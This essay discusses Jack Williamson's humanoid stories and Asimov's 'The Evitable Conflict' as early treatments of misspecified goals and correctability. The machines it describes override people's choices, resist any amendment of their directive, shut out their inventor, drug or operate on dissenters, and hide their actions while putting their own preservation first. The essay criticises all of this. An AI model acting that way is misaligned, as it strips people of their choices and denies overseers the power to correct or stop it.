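# Jack Williamson's Humanoids, the machines that protect people into helplessness

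## The stories and where they came from

"With Folded Hands" is a 1947 science fiction novelette by the American writer Jack Williamson. In it, small black robots called humanoids arrive in an ordinary town, offer to do all its work for free, and end up running every part of the residents' lives. They never abandon their one rule, the Prime Directive, which is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Williamson continued the idea in a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), and a sequel, *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

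Writers on AI connect the stories with two much later ideas, AI alignment and misspecified goals. AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. A misspecified goal is one whose stated form leaves out or distorts something its author wanted. Williamson had neither term when he wrote the stories, and even "artificial intelligence" dates only from 1955.

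Williamson (1908–2006) spent his first three years on a ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico and most of the rest of his childhood on poor land in Texas and New Mexico. He told the critic Larry McCaffery in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991) that he had had six years of schooling when he sold his first story. The magazine *Amazing Stories* printed it in 1928, when he was twenty, and he was still publishing novels in 2005. In the 1930s he wrote space adventures such as *The Legion of Space* for the pulps, which were cheap fiction magazines. He went back to college in middle age, earned a doctorate in English with a dissertation on H. G. Wells, and taught at Eastern New Mexico University, where he started one of the earliest college courses on science fiction. In 1976 the Science Fiction Writers of America made him its second Grand Master, after Robert Heinlein.

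### The plot of "With Folded Hands"

Underhill sells androids, which are big, clumsy household robots, in the small town of Two Rivers, and he owes the bank money. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a gleaming new showroom for a rival machine from a distant planet, Wing IV. The humanoids inside know his name. They employ no salesmen and ask for no payment, and they soon win his customers and take over his bank and his kitchen. His wife, Aurora, is delighted with them.

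Aurora has also taken in a lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, who is building something out of palladium in the apartment over the garage. Sledge is the humanoids' inventor. He made them on Wing IV after a war that his own physics made possible, and he ran them from one great brain there, Humanoid Central. When he saw how people lived under their care, he tried to change the Prime Directive, and the humanoids expelled him. He has been running from them ever since.

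Underhill helps Sledge finish his device, a beam meant to set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV, 109 light-years away, and destroy the brain. They fire it, and it fails. The humanoids take Sledge for surgery. He comes back with no memory of his former life and says he is happy. Underhill, badly frightened, assures the nearest humanoid that he is perfectly happy too and that it won't have to operate on him. The humanoids drive him home. He sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

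### Publication

The story opened the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, then the leading magazine in the field, under the line "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!" John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, was famous for giving ideas to his writers, but Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote this story without consulting Campbell, who liked it and bought it.

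Campbell had become interested in Joseph Rhine, a Duke University researcher who was looking for evidence of telepathy and similar powers, and he suggested that Williamson read him. Williamson did, and for a few days was "halfway persuaded". The reading led to a novel with a new planet, a new hero and a cast of psychics, which *Astounding* serialised as "...And Searching Mind" from March to May 1948. Simon & Schuster published it as *The Humanoids* the next year. Williamson was never comfortable with its ending, and he tried out an alternative in *The Humanoid Touch*. *The Humanoids* sold more copies and was translated into more languages than anything else he had written, but he called the novelette his favourite because it had come out exactly as he wanted.

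NBC's radio series *Dimension X* broadcast a half-hour version of the novelette on April 15, 1950, according to Tangent Online's page on the series. *Star Trek* later bought the story, and Williamson worked on the script for a long time with the novelist A. E. van Vogt. Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, liked the last draft, but somebody at the network turned it down. In 2018 the Libertarian Futurist Society gave the novelette its Prometheus Hall of Fame award for classic fiction.

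The first readers of "With Folded Hands", in *Astounding*, were used to robots that meant well. Isaac Asimov had set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the magazine in 1942, with Campbell's help, and the first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Stoddard treats the story as a reply to Asimov, in which Williamson looked at the kindly robot from another side instead of going back to the older story of the hostile one. This is a fair description of the story, but it is less clear that the story began as a reply, since Williamson did not mention Asimov when McCaffery asked him about its origins.

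### Williamson's account of its origins

McCaffery recorded his conversations with Williamson in the mid-1980s at Williamson's house in Portales, New Mexico, and the journal *Science Fiction Studies* printed them in July 1991. Williamson was in his late seventies when they spoke, and he was explaining something he had written at about thirty-eight. But he was careful to separate what he had been thinking about when he wrote it from what he worked out afterwards.

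Williamson wrote the novelette just after the Second World War, when, as he put it, the shadow of the atomic bomb had fallen over science fiction. He said it grew out of a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might have disastrous results in the long run. Sledge's history in the story supports this account. He tells Underhill that as a young college instructor he worked out a few pages of mathematics about the forces inside the atom. The military authorities cleared the paper for publication because nobody, including Sledge, saw a weapon in it, and a journal abroad reprinted it. Then somebody, probably by accident, detonated a deposit of heavy ore. The survivors struck back at the people they thought had attacked them, and within a year the war had killed almost everything on the planet. Sledge built the humanoids to make up for this, and they too did harm he had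 not intended.

(Even the editorial in that issue of *Astounding* came from the same world. It was about Teflon, a plastic so resistant to everything that its makers could hardly mould it, and which the Manhattan Project had used for gaskets.)

Williamson got the idea for the story he was working on from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut who travels with a robot. The robot was plainly better suited to space, because gravity, heat, cold and radiation did it no harm. Rereading the fragment gave him a sense of how inferior people are, in many ways, to the machines they make, and he called that recognition the essence of the new story. In his notes he stated its theme, that the perfect machine would prove to be "perfectly destructive".

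Traces of the astronaut and his robot seem to survive in the finished text, though Williamson did not point them out. Sledge builds the first humanoids on a plain of radioactive mud, where he falls desperately ill despite his armour and breathing mask, while his machines keep working unharmed. Later, a humanoid working as a traffic policeman tells Underhill that its kind are superior because they are metal and plastic and he is mostly water.

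In the note, Williamson proposed that the harm would come from the machine being as good as its maker could wish. Sledge says much the same of himself: "I tried to build a perfect machine. I was altogether too successful." Robots in fiction ordinarily go wrong by breaking down, rebelling or falling into the wrong hands, and each of those failures leaves open the hope of a better robot. The proposition also fits the way Williamson said he always worked. He started from an abstract idea, thought through what followed from it, and only then looked for a plot and characters.

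Williamson saw his own childhood in the story only much later. McCaffery suggested that it could be about a child rebelling against a mother's protection, and Williamson agreed and told him about the ranch. It stood high in the Sierra Madre with no close neighbours, and the house had curtains instead of a door. His mother was afraid of kidnappers, scorpions, mountain lions and bears, and when bulls fought outside, she saw nothing to stop them from coming in. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it past the age when he needed to be crawling on the floor. He did not blame her, since the floor was mud and there really were scorpions. But he said the crib became "a psychological prison", and it left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection. He was certain that this distrust had become the governing emotion of both the novelette and *The Humanoids*.

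The crib is weaker evidence of what Williamson meant to write than the bomb or the fragment. He was under three at the time, and he told the story partly as something he had been given to understand. He had also been through two years of psychoanalysis, in 1936–37 and 1940–41, and still called himself a Freudian, so he was disposed to find his infancy in his fiction, and his interviewer invited him to. He may still be right, and the crib accounts for the humanoids' tenderness, which is hard to trace to Hiroshima or, as far as one can tell, to the robot in the fragment. The humanoids coo and fuss and take away the darts. Williamson said that as a child he had felt trapped by people he "couldn't hate because I loved them", and Underhill is in something like that position when he watches Aurora glow with pleasure at what the humanoid has done to her hair.

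### His view of technology

Williamson supported the use of technology, though a reader who knew only the novelette might think he wanted the machines gone. He told Dave Truesdale (1976), in *Classic Jack Williamson Interview*, that people could no longer live without technology or save themselves without it, and that they would do better to use it sanely than to decide it was bad and give up. Looking back over fifty years of science fiction, he was struck most by the loss of faith in technology and the future. He hoped to see that faith return, and he had particular hopes for computers.

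He held to this a decade later. When McCaffery brought up the novelist Ursula Le Guin and the idea of a society without technological progress, Williamson called any utopia without technology "simply wrongheaded". He argued that every advance since fire had wrecked old ways of living and hurt people, but had also let more people live, and live better. He added that forest fires had injured more people than accidents in nuclear laboratories. He thought the public had been too trusting before the war and had since become too gloomy, and he accused the New Wave writers of the 1960s of being terrified of technology and ignorant of science. The fear behind "With Folded Hands", of where well-meant inventions can lead, was real, and he said it was still relevant, but he did not conclude that people should stop inventing.

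His politics are harder to determine. The Prometheus award honours the story as a defence of liberty, and Williamson gave that reading some support. When McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could stand for any protective arrangement that ends up constricting people, such as a seat belt, a family or a government, Williamson answered, "Exactly." But he went on to say that total freedom could be as destructive as total control, and that the West was in danger from having exaggerated individual freedom. Richard Centner, a retired army officer, used to talk with Williamson at a drugstore in Portales when he was a young radio reporter. In a comment under Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, Centner writes that he once praised the story as a portrait of tyranny with good intentions. Williamson seemed shocked, told him that wasn't it at all, and said the story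 was about the danger of misused technology. This is weak evidence, because it is one man's memory of a conversation from decades ago, and it is hard to reconcile with Williamson's answer to McCaffery. But it does agree with the note about the perfect machine, which doesn't mention governments.

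## How a rule to protect people becomes total control

In Williamson's *The Humanoids* (1996), a reissue that prints the novelette before the novel, the first humanoid Underhill meets wears the Prime Directive on a yellow name plate. The rule joins three duties, to serve, to obey and to guard, with "and", and has no provision for conflicts between them. The line above the story in *Astounding Science Fiction* had already hinted that guarding was the dangerous one. Williamson shows the consequences through a series of small quarrels about doors, cars and kitchens, all of which Underhill loses.

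### Serve, obey, guard

The humanoids take serving to mean doing every task, whether or not anyone has asked. When they rebuild Underhill's house with doors that only they can open, he asks for doorknobs so he can get into the bathroom by himself. A humanoid replies that people have no need to open doors because its service includes every task, and it doesn't claim that doorknobs are dangerous. On Wing IV, Sledge found that scholarship had become pointless because the humanoids could answer any question. Underhill's eleven-year-old daughter, Gay, wants to be a great musician. Nobody forbids her to play the violin, but she gives it up because she knows she will never play as well as her new teachers. So even a machine with a duty to serve but none to guard would leave people with much less to do.

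The humanoids obey mostly at the beginning, and in small things. When Underhill finds one in his kitchen and orders it out, it answers that his wife, Aurora, has accepted a free trial and that it can't leave unless she asks. Some weeks later, Aurora asks her husband in tears whether they can ever get rid of the machines. The humanoid beside him answers for him that its function is to serve all men, forever. She never directly orders it to leave, but its reply leaves little doubt that it would refuse.

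The humanoids put guarding people ahead of serving and obeying them. In the later scenes of the story, as printed in Sam Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time*, they ban more and more. Aurora may not cook, because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. The humanoids take her needles, her car and her sweets, since being even slightly overweight shortens life. Her ten-year-old son Frank loses his football, boxing gloves, pocketknife, slingshot and skates. When Underhill sarcastically asks whether the new game room will have wooden blocks, a humanoid explains that wood is hard and can splinter, and offers him plastic ones. He can't work his own bathroom taps, because somebody might use them to drown himself.

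The ban on novels is harder to explain, since a novel can't physically injure anyone. The humanoids remove Aurora's because the books deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations, which makes sense only if unhappiness is a kind of harm. The Prime Directive contains nothing about happiness, but the humanoids mention it almost every time they explain themselves. One tells Underhill that they exist only to increase "the happiness and safety of mankind". Sledge also says he built the system to ensure people's safety and happiness, then quotes the directive as if it meant the same thing. Williamson leaves open whether Sledge made happiness one of the machines' goals or they arrived at it themselves.

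Because the humanoids also count unhappiness as harm, they treat a man's hatred of them with surgery and drugs. If harm meant only injury, they could leave him alone, since his hatred puts him in no danger.

The priority of guarding people has one exception. Sledge knew how to exempt people from protection, but he exempted only himself. The humanoids may not touch him, enter his rooms, help him or hinder him unless he asks. They leave him alone in a shabby apartment, even though he has a bad heart and his food is going stale. They override his immunity only when he threatens the directive itself, and one of them tells him that their respect for his freedom is "subordinate to the Prime Directive". When he collapses after his weapon fails, a humanoid stands over him and does nothing, because the danger to the directive has passed and the immunity applies again. In practice, the humanoids put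 keeping the directive in force first, Sledge's immunity second, guarding people third and obeying them last.

### The takeover of Two Rivers

The humanoids take over the town without violence, and they begin by asking. The morning after Underhill finds the showroom, a humanoid is waiting in his office with a form that would assign his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for service. It first calls the form a legal formality, then the most efficient plan for "the control and liquidation of private enterprises". When Underhill says he would rather run his own business, support his own family and take care of himself, it tells him that this "is impossible, under the Prime Directive."

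The humanoid calls this impossible, although he has been doing it for fifteen years. Its reason is that people no longer need to care for themselves because the humanoids will do it. He can't release the humanoid from that duty by refusing, because the duty doesn't depend on whether a person wants the care.

The humanoids soon lodge a large deposit with the bank, which stops lending to Underhill and calls in his debts. One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work. The trucking company that delivers his last androids has already signed itself over. Before long humanoids are working at the bank, which files for his bankruptcy, and assisting the judges and attorneys in the case. A humanoid drives the bulldozer into his agency. Underhill never signs the form, but after Sledge's defeat a humanoid tells him he must accept the total service anyway. Most people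 do sign, which makes the takeover quicker and quieter. Sledge admits that he planned such methods himself while he was still working at Humanoid Central.

The traffic stop is a fairer test of the humanoids' reasoning, because Underhill is in the wrong. Driving home in a rage, he goes through a stop light into cross traffic, and a humanoid helping the police pulls him over. Without fining or threatening him, it points out that he has endangered human life. It then says that driving is much too dangerous for human beings in general, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that a town under complete supervision will need no police. Its argument has gone from one bad driver to all drivers, and from driving to everything else, and Underhill's only reply is that it is too perfect.

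### Why Sledge locked the rule

The humanoids can do this everywhere at once because they are all one machine. Each draws its power and instructions from Humanoid Central by beams of rhodomagnetism, a fictional force that crosses any distance instantly. They all know whatever one of them learns, so a unit just out of its packing crate can greet Underhill by name. He can't find a humanoid that disagrees with the others or appeal one's decision to another.

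Sledge wanted a single brain, Central, partly because it would be cleverer. Earlier robots each had their own relays and batteries, and were weak and stupid. He then thought it "worst of all" that people could tamper with them, and he believed he could protect Central from any human meddling.

His history explains why he wanted that. He spent one war designing military robots in an underground laboratory, while the woman he hoped to marry joined a biological weapons project, where a virus escaped and killed everyone on the project. Robots fought the next war, which his own mathematics had made possible. When he then tried to design robots that could never be used for war or crime, politicians and soldiers pressed him for unrestricted ones so they could loot other planets. He fled with a few machines to a continent where everybody was dead. By then he had lost all faith in people, and he set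 out to build robots "able to save men from themselves".

Sledge therefore deliberately removed correctability, which is people's power to change or stop a machine after it has been put to work. He considered this the best feature of the design. His reason was sensible, since if the inventor could change the rule, a general who controlled the inventor could change it too. But Sledge didn't allow for the possibility that the rule itself might be wrong and that he might be the one to discover it.

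A man crossed burning lava fields to kill Sledge, the humanoids' inventor. Sledge had assumed that nearly everyone was grateful, so the man's hatred puzzled him, and he took a cruise around Wing IV to see what could have caused it. He came back determined to rewrite the directive so that people could "risk their lives if they pleased". Because his design did not distinguish an inventor with second thoughts from a warlord, the humanoids kept him from the relays, told him he had become as dangerous as any other man, and put him off the planet.

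Later attempts to break the lock strengthened it. The humanoids learned from the assassin's equipment how to shield Central, which is why Sledge's beam failed decades later. They had known about the beam and let him finish it because the heavy metals for their power plants were limited and his process would give them unlimited energy. He had also published his physics on several planets, hoping people could use it to resist. This made matters worse, because under the humanoids' rule, people who know dangerous things need the most protection.

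### The argument in five premises

Williamson never sets the story out as an argument, but it contains one:

1. The duty to guard people has no limit. No risk is too small to act on, and nothing else weighs against it.
2. Almost everything people do carries some risk.
3. The machine judges what counts as harm.
4. The machine has the power to act on its judgment.
5. Nobody can amend the rule.

If all five premises hold, the machine will forbid or take over nearly everything people do, and they will have no way to stop it. This can happen without malice or a fault in the machine's wiring. Removing any one premise changes the outcome, though sometimes less than one would hope.

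The duty to guard could be limited so that the humanoids stepped in only against grave dangers, or only when one person endangered another. They would still stop Underhill at the crossroads, but Aurora would get back her kitchen and her needles. This is close to the amendment Sledge wanted. However, someone would have to decide where grave danger begins, and the limit wouldn't help Gay, who gave up music because the humanoids played so well.

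The humanoids are trying to remove the risk from ordinary life, which no designer can do. With plastic blocks, soft floors and windows that people can't open, they are building a town where nothing within reach can hurt anyone. If they ever finished, they could stop forbidding things, but people would be no freer because there would be very little left to do.

If Aurora could judge for herself what harms her, she would keep her sweets and her novels. But one person can't settle every case alone. Underhill's driving endangers strangers, and a ten-year-old boy probably shouldn't make the final decision about using a slingshot. Before the humanoids came, courts and parents handled such cases, often badly. Letting Aurora judge would also protect her only as long as the humanoids left her mind alone.

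Without the humanoids' power, the rule would be almost comic. Underhill already owns a household android, which clears away dinner before anyone has eaten and needs slow, repeated orders to put the plates back. If it followed the Prime Directive, it would be a nuisance, lumbering after the family and objecting when they used cutlery. But a machine with an unlimited duty to protect people has a reason to acquire more power, as the humanoids do when they take over Sledge's invention, so its weakness might not last.

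If Sledge had been able to amend the rule, the humanoids would have run Wing IV for some years and then stopped soon after he returned from his cruise. They would still have done terrible things in the meantime, and anyone who reached the relays could have used them as an army, which is the danger he built the lock to prevent. Even so, the premise that the rule can't be amended matters more than the others, because people who can amend the rule can also limit it, take back the right to judge what harms them, or cut the machines' power once they see the need.

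### A drive to the park

A small calculation brings out how much depends on the missing limit. The example and its numbers are invented for illustration and have no source in Williamson. A woman wants to drive herself to the park. A humanoid offers to drive her instead, and for simplicity it never crashes. If she drives, the chance of a serious crash, *p*, is 1 in 100,000. Such a crash counts as 10,000 units of harm, *H*. The expected harm of her drive is the chance multiplied by the harm:

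*p* × *H* = 1/100,000 × 10,000 = 0.1 units.

A machine that only minimises expected harm takes the wheel, because the expected harm is 0.1 if she drives and zero if it does. Better brakes wouldn't change this. Even if they cut the chance of a crash to one in a billion, the expected harm would be 0.00001, which is still more than zero. As long as a perfectly safe alternative exists, the rule forbids every drive that carries any risk.

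A different rule also includes the value, *v*, that she places on driving herself, beyond getting to the park. The machine lets her drive whenever *v* is greater than *p* × *H*. If *v* is 1 unit, the drive has a net value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so she can go. With these numbers, the rule permits any drive with a risk below 1 in 10,000. It would still stop a man from driving in a rage through cross traffic. If his chance of a serious crash is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 10 units, which is more than any ordinary pleasure in driving is worth.

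The second rule is much closer to how people think about driving, but somebody has to choose the 1 and the 10,000. If the humanoid decides that she only wants to reach the park, then driving herself adds nothing, *v* is zero, and driving is banned again. Or it could accept her figure for *v* but decide that a crash is worse than she thinks, at 200,000 units. The expected harm then rises to 2, and driving is still banned. The humanoid could reach either figure honestly. When it calls it unnecessary for people to open doors, it has, in effect, already set the value of opening one's own door at zero. So a better formula gives little protection if the machine chooses the numbers and nobody can correct them.

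### Asimov's robots under a similar rule

Isaac Asimov's robots follow much the same rule but mostly do people good. In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) compares the Three Laws of Robotics with the Prime Directive and finds that they share the same basic assumptions but lead to opposite results. Stoddard attributes the difference largely to Asimov's and Williamson's politics. The wording also differs, since Asimov explicitly ranked his laws. The First Law, on harm to people, overrides the Second, which requires obedience, and both override the Third, which requires a robot to protect itself. Because preventing harm comes before obedience, one would expect Asimov's robots to behave like the humanoids.

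In "Little Lost Robot", a story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a rule to protect people overrides their own judgment. Physicists on a space station sometimes have to work briefly in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them, but whenever one steps into it, the nearest robot rushes in to drag him out. The men explain that half an hour is safe, and the robots answer that a man might forget and stay for an hour. The men order the robots to keep away, but the robots' laws rank obedience below protecting people. Williamson's humanoids could have used the same reasoning about Aurora's stove.

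The physicists get out of this because the manufacturer can still change the First Law in new robots. It builds them a few that must not injure people but needn't prevent harm from other causes, and these robots let the men work. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is horrified. She points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it was fast enough to catch it, and then not catch it. Amending a rule of this kind can be expected to create a new danger, but the manufacturer can at least do it. Nobody on Wing IV can amend the humanoids' rule, and that explains the different outcomes at least as much as the politics does.

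The last story in the collection, "The Evitable Conflict", removes that way out too. It appeared in 1950, three years after "With Folded Hands", so Williamson can't have been answering it. Four great computers, the Machines, direct the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, is investigating small errors in their results and suspects that a group of businessmen who dislike the Machines has been ignoring their instructions. Calvin explains the errors differently. She says the Machines apply the First Law to humanity as a whole and put their own preservation first, since their destruction would harm humanity. They have been arranging the errors so that their opponents lose their positions as gently as possible, as when one man loses his factory and gets another job.

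Stoddard notes that the humanoids also preserve themselves, which the Prime Directive doesn't mention, because otherwise they couldn't guard anyone. Asimov ranked self-preservation last among his laws, but in "The Evitable Conflict" the duty to prevent harm makes it the Machines' first priority. That duty also extends to people's happiness. Calvin guesses that the Machines won't explain what they are doing because the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which the Machines must not do. She also says that nobody can stop them now.

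Asimov nevertheless presents this guardianship favourably. Byerley calls it horrible, and Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!", because it means an end to war and economic conflict. Her case is stronger than a humanoid's would be. The Machines look after humanity as a whole, so they have no reason to confiscate anyone's needles, and they still depend on people for work they can't do, such as judging cotton by its feel. But Byerley questions the officials who run the world's four regions and never visits a family like the Underhills, so the story gives little idea of how ordinary households experience the arrangement.

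## Whether people made happy by force have been harmed

The humanoids keep Aurora safe but make her miserable. Adding happiness to the Prime Directive would not fix this, because Williamson's humanoids already care about happiness a great deal. Changing an unhappy woman's life can make her happy, but changing her to suit the life she has also works and is often quicker. The humanoids do this by operating on Sledge's brain in "With Folded Hands" and with a drug, euphoride, in *The Humanoids*.

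A rule about happiness gives a machine no reason to avoid the drug. Suppose a bored woman rates her days at 4 out of 10. Interesting work would raise her rating only to 7, because it brings disappointments as well as pleasures. The drug would raise it to 10 by leaving her unable to feel dissatisfied. A machine that only maximises the rating will choose the drug, even if her rating is already 9. It would choose the work only if its rule also took into account where the rating came from.

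### The plot of *The Humanoids*

The novel takes place on another planet, about ninety years after the novelette. Its hero, Clay Forester, is a physicist at Starmont, an observatory on a desert mountain. The serial version in Astounding (1948) gives him and some other characters different names and opens with a long description of the life the humanoids are about to interrupt.

The staff at Starmont watch the neighbouring planets for weapons tests. This work is a cover for Project Thunderbolt, which is housed in a vault a hundred feet underground. Forester has built missiles there that fly faster than light and can break the crust of a planet. Nine men know about them. The likely enemy is the Triplanet Powers, a group of rival human colonies. Forester believes that the owner of such a weapon must be ready to use it instantly or die by it, so he sleeps on a cot beside the launcher and lives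 on coffee, sandwiches and vitamin pills. When a stranger asks to meet him away from the base, he warns his staff that they may have to smash the enemy's planets first.

The supernova that led him to this physics also interrupted his honeymoon. His wife, Ruth, an expert on calculating machines, kept making plans to finish it, but eventually stopped mentioning it. She now manages the observatory's money to fill her days.

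The humanoids end the threat of war. They also put an end to Forester's research, tobacco, alcohol and driving. They house the couple in a palace, and when Ruth complains that she is bored, they give her euphoride. In *Wonder's Child*, a 1983 interview recorded by Tibbetts, Williamson said the drug reduced people who resisted to "a kind of childlike robot", though Ruth had hardly resisted.

Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers. Their leader, Mark White, has gathered a stage telepath, a clairvoyant, a gambler whose dice always come up seven, and Jane Carter, a girl of about nine who can move herself anywhere by thought. They plan to reach Wing IV and add a sentence to the Prime Directive that would forbid the humanoids to serve or defend anyone except at that person's command, or to restrain anyone against his will, "for men must be free".

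They never manage it. Forester discovers that psychic powers depend on a physical force linked to platinum, gold and mercury, but the humanoids have discovered it too. They have nearly finished a second brain that uses it, with help from Frank Ironsmith, an easy-going mathematician from Starmont. The humanoids capture White and the others and brainwash them. Forester and Jane try three times to destroy the new brain, but Forester finds that his new powers will not work for hatred or destruction. He also learns that Ruth has her mind back and has left him for Ironsmith.

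Forester then meets Warren Mansfield, the novel's version of Sledge. Sledge spent his last years trying to destroy the humanoids, but Mansfield defends them, patiently and kindly. Forester isn't persuaded, and the humanoids alter his mind against his will. He wakes to find that thirty years have passed and that he no longer sees any reason to resist. White is now enthusiastic about the humanoids. Jane is leaving for the Andromeda galaxy to choose planets for people and humanoids to settle.

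### The case for the humanoids

Without the humanoids, a handful of exhausted men on Forester's planet would have controlled weapons that could kill everyone on a planet. Ruth recovered from euphoride, but a missile would have killed her. Preventing such an attack might justify a great loss of freedom.

Williamson himself took the danger seriously. When McCaffery suggested that the novel shows technology advancing faster than people's minds can follow, Williamson agreed that this was basically still his view. He believed that evolution had given people aggressive instincts, which were useful up to a point, but that nuclear weapons now made it possible for those instincts to end evolution altogether. He hoped people could find healthier outlets for their aggression, perhaps in literature, and he didn't suggest handing control to machines.

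Jane's history also counts in the humanoids' favour, because they would have fed her and kept her out of danger. A petty criminal had tried to make her a shoplifter, and the authorities had locked her in a reform school. White, who calls his army "three men and a brilliant child", is kind to her, and she adores him. But when Ironsmith offers her ice cream at the Starmont gate, she turns it down because White says she has no time to eat. A few minutes later she is inside a guarded weapons vault on his orders.

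People do end up content under the humanoids. Before they came, Forester had a ruined stomach, a failing marriage and nightmares about spies. Thirty years later he is at peace. If a life goes well exactly to the extent that it feels good to the person living it, then the humanoids have helped him, and his earlier objections no longer matter.

### The case against

The argument from war justifies much less than what the humanoids do, since they could have stopped the war and left Ruth alone. Taking away Forester's missiles protects the people the missiles would kill, so it is not paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Giving Ruth euphoride is purely paternalistic, because her boredom endangered nobody.

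The rebels' sentence would not have distinguished these two cases either. It forbids the humanoids to restrain any man against his will, even a man at a missile launcher. Under it, Ruth would have kept her mind, but the war would have been possible again. A better amendment would let the humanoids stop people from killing one another and forbid them to alter anyone's mind without consent.

That leaves the contentment itself. Later approval can be good evidence that an unwelcome treatment helped. A man whose parents made him practise the piano may be glad of it at thirty, and this counts for something because he could have ended up resenting it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the pupils who really benefited are glad later, and 20 per cent of those who did not. These figures are invented too. Gladness is then four times as likely from a pupil who benefited:

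P(glad | helped) ÷ P(glad | not helped) = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

Forester's treatment makes him approve of it whether or not it was good for him. Because the probability that he approves is 1 in either case, his approval shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the treatment. The approval of a million contented patients shouldn't either, since they too would have approved regardless.

Someone who thinks that feeling good is all that matters can accept this without being troubled, because on that view Forester's contentment is itself the benefit and doesn't need to be evidence of anything. Ruth's case makes the view harder to hold. Once her mind is her own again, she leaves her husband, who was never there, and goes to Ironsmith, whom she had been seeing before she married. In the serial, the sergeant at the gate always thought she and Ironsmith would have been happy together. On euphoride she couldn't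 have made the choice to leave, or known there was one to make. But if only the feeling counts, whoever restored her mind harmed her, unless she was even happier with Ironsmith than she had been on the drug.

A more difficult objection is that other people shape everyone's mind without asking. Williamson told McCaffery that human beings are born formless and that their instincts, family, school and society make them what they are. If approval doesn't count when someone else shaped the mind that gives it, nobody's approval counts. But people can turn against an ordinary upbringing, as Williamson turned against his crib, while Forester's treatment is meant to make such a change of mind impossible.

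Forester's refusal is better evidence of what he wanted than his later approval. Mansfield had explained the humanoids to him, so he wasn't refusing out of ignorance. A defender of the treatment could reply that he was in no state to judge. He had just lost his wife and was full of hatred, and doctors sometimes treat a delirious patient who fights them off. But they do this so that the patient can make decisions again, including whether to dismiss them. Forester never gets that chance, so on this account he was harmed even if every day of his new life is pleasant, and so was Ruth while the drug lasted.

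Ironsmith offers the best evidence for the humanoids because he accepts them without any treatment. Kirkus Reviews (1949) called him the "one strong man" among the defenders, who "sees compromise as an answer". His acceptance counts for more than Forester's, but he faces none of the restrictions that other people do, as Anders Monsen noted in a 2007 review for *Prometheus*, the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter. Ironsmith might have felt differently if he had been restricted as Aurora was in her kitchen.

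### The disputed ending

Readers have never agreed whether Forester's cure is a happy ending. Some of the confusion goes back to Campbell, who, Williamson told Tibbetts, had wanted a sequel to the novelette. The line under the title of the first instalment in Astounding describes what the robots did as "precisely what man needed—though he hated it!" Campbell may well have written that line, but it is unsigned.

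In the published novel, the rebels' psychic powers get them as far as Wing IV, but the humanoids win. The rebels have these powers because of Campbell's enthusiasm for telepathy. People sometimes say the powers defeat the robots, and McCaffery assumed this when he asked Williamson whether the idea was Campbell's. Williamson said yes, Campbell had come up with that conclusion, but then described nearly the opposite. He had started the book partly convinced that nothing could ever destroy perfect machines, and he planned for the humanoids to learn the powers themselves and use them to brainwash humanity completely.

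Williamson meant the result as a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people whom the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. But a brainwashed man would describe the last scene in the same words as a man who had honestly changed his mind. Readers need a judge other than Forester, and the only obvious candidate is Mansfield. In the novelette, the humanoids operated on the inventor, there called Sledge, until he was happy. The novel changes his history as well as his name, so this doesn't prove that they did the same to Mansfield, but it is a reason to be careful with his testimony.

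Williamson said that about fifty newspapers reviewed the book and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. He was probably exaggerating, but later readers do disagree. Kirkus Reviews, describing the 1996 reissue, found the novel "more hopeful" than the novelette. Monsen found "a sort of depressing ambiguity" and compared it with the endings of George Orwell's *1984* and Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, in which the state breaks the rebel. Stoddard is also reminded of *1984*, but leaves open whether the book endorses the humanoids sincerely or with grim irony.

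Williamson's intention favours the tragic reading, but it can't settle the matter, because he was recalling it more than thirty-five years later and thought he had failed to carry it out. He was also inconsistent about how bad the failure was. He told Tibbetts that "ambiguity is not really bad", although he thought the novelette had said the same thing more effectively, but he told McCaffery that the ending was unsatisfactory. He tried an alternative in the 1980 sequel. Fantasy Literature's review, *The Humanoid Touch by Jack Williamson*, places that book after two unsuccessful attempts to stop the humanoids, so he at least didn't go back and let the rebels win.

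### The humanoids as a government

Many of the story's admirers have read the humanoids as a government that looks after its citizens too well. Stoddard develops this reading in the most detail. In the 1940s, American liberals saw government agencies as obedient servants of the voters, while conservatives saw regulation as a way to destroy free markets in the name of public welfare. The humanoids fit the conservative view. Stoddard compares their takeover of Two Rivers with the old socialist programme of "expropriation of the expropriators". In the novel, an opponent of the humanoids says he is fighting for the worth, dignity and rights of each individual, which is also how opponents of socialism talked.

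The comparison works well for the bankruptcy court but less well for the palace where Ruth is bored, because a planned economy still needs workers and the humanoids don't need anyone. Williamson's own version was broader. He told Tibbetts that the humanoids were a kind of metaphor for society, which limits individual freedom more and more as technology comes to drive it, and that he thought this was really happening. That metaphor also covers the seat belts he had discussed with McCaffery.

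Seat belt laws are a good test of how far the political reading goes. A law that makes a driver wear a seat belt for his own safety is paternalistic, like the humanoids' ban on Aurora's needles. But the driver can still hate the law, complain about it and vote for someone who promises to repeal it, whereas euphoride would take away his wish to complain. A person can therefore support seat belt laws and still think the humanoids do Ruth a terrible wrong.

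Monsen is sympathetic to the libertarian reading and mentions seat belt laws himself, but he also observes that many people enjoy being taken care of, which is a difficulty for that reading. Most people in Two Rivers sign the humanoids' form without a fight. If they understood what they were signing and could leave whenever they liked, a libertarian would have little to object to, however dull their lives became. The libertarian objection has to be that the form was misleading and that nobody could ever withdraw.

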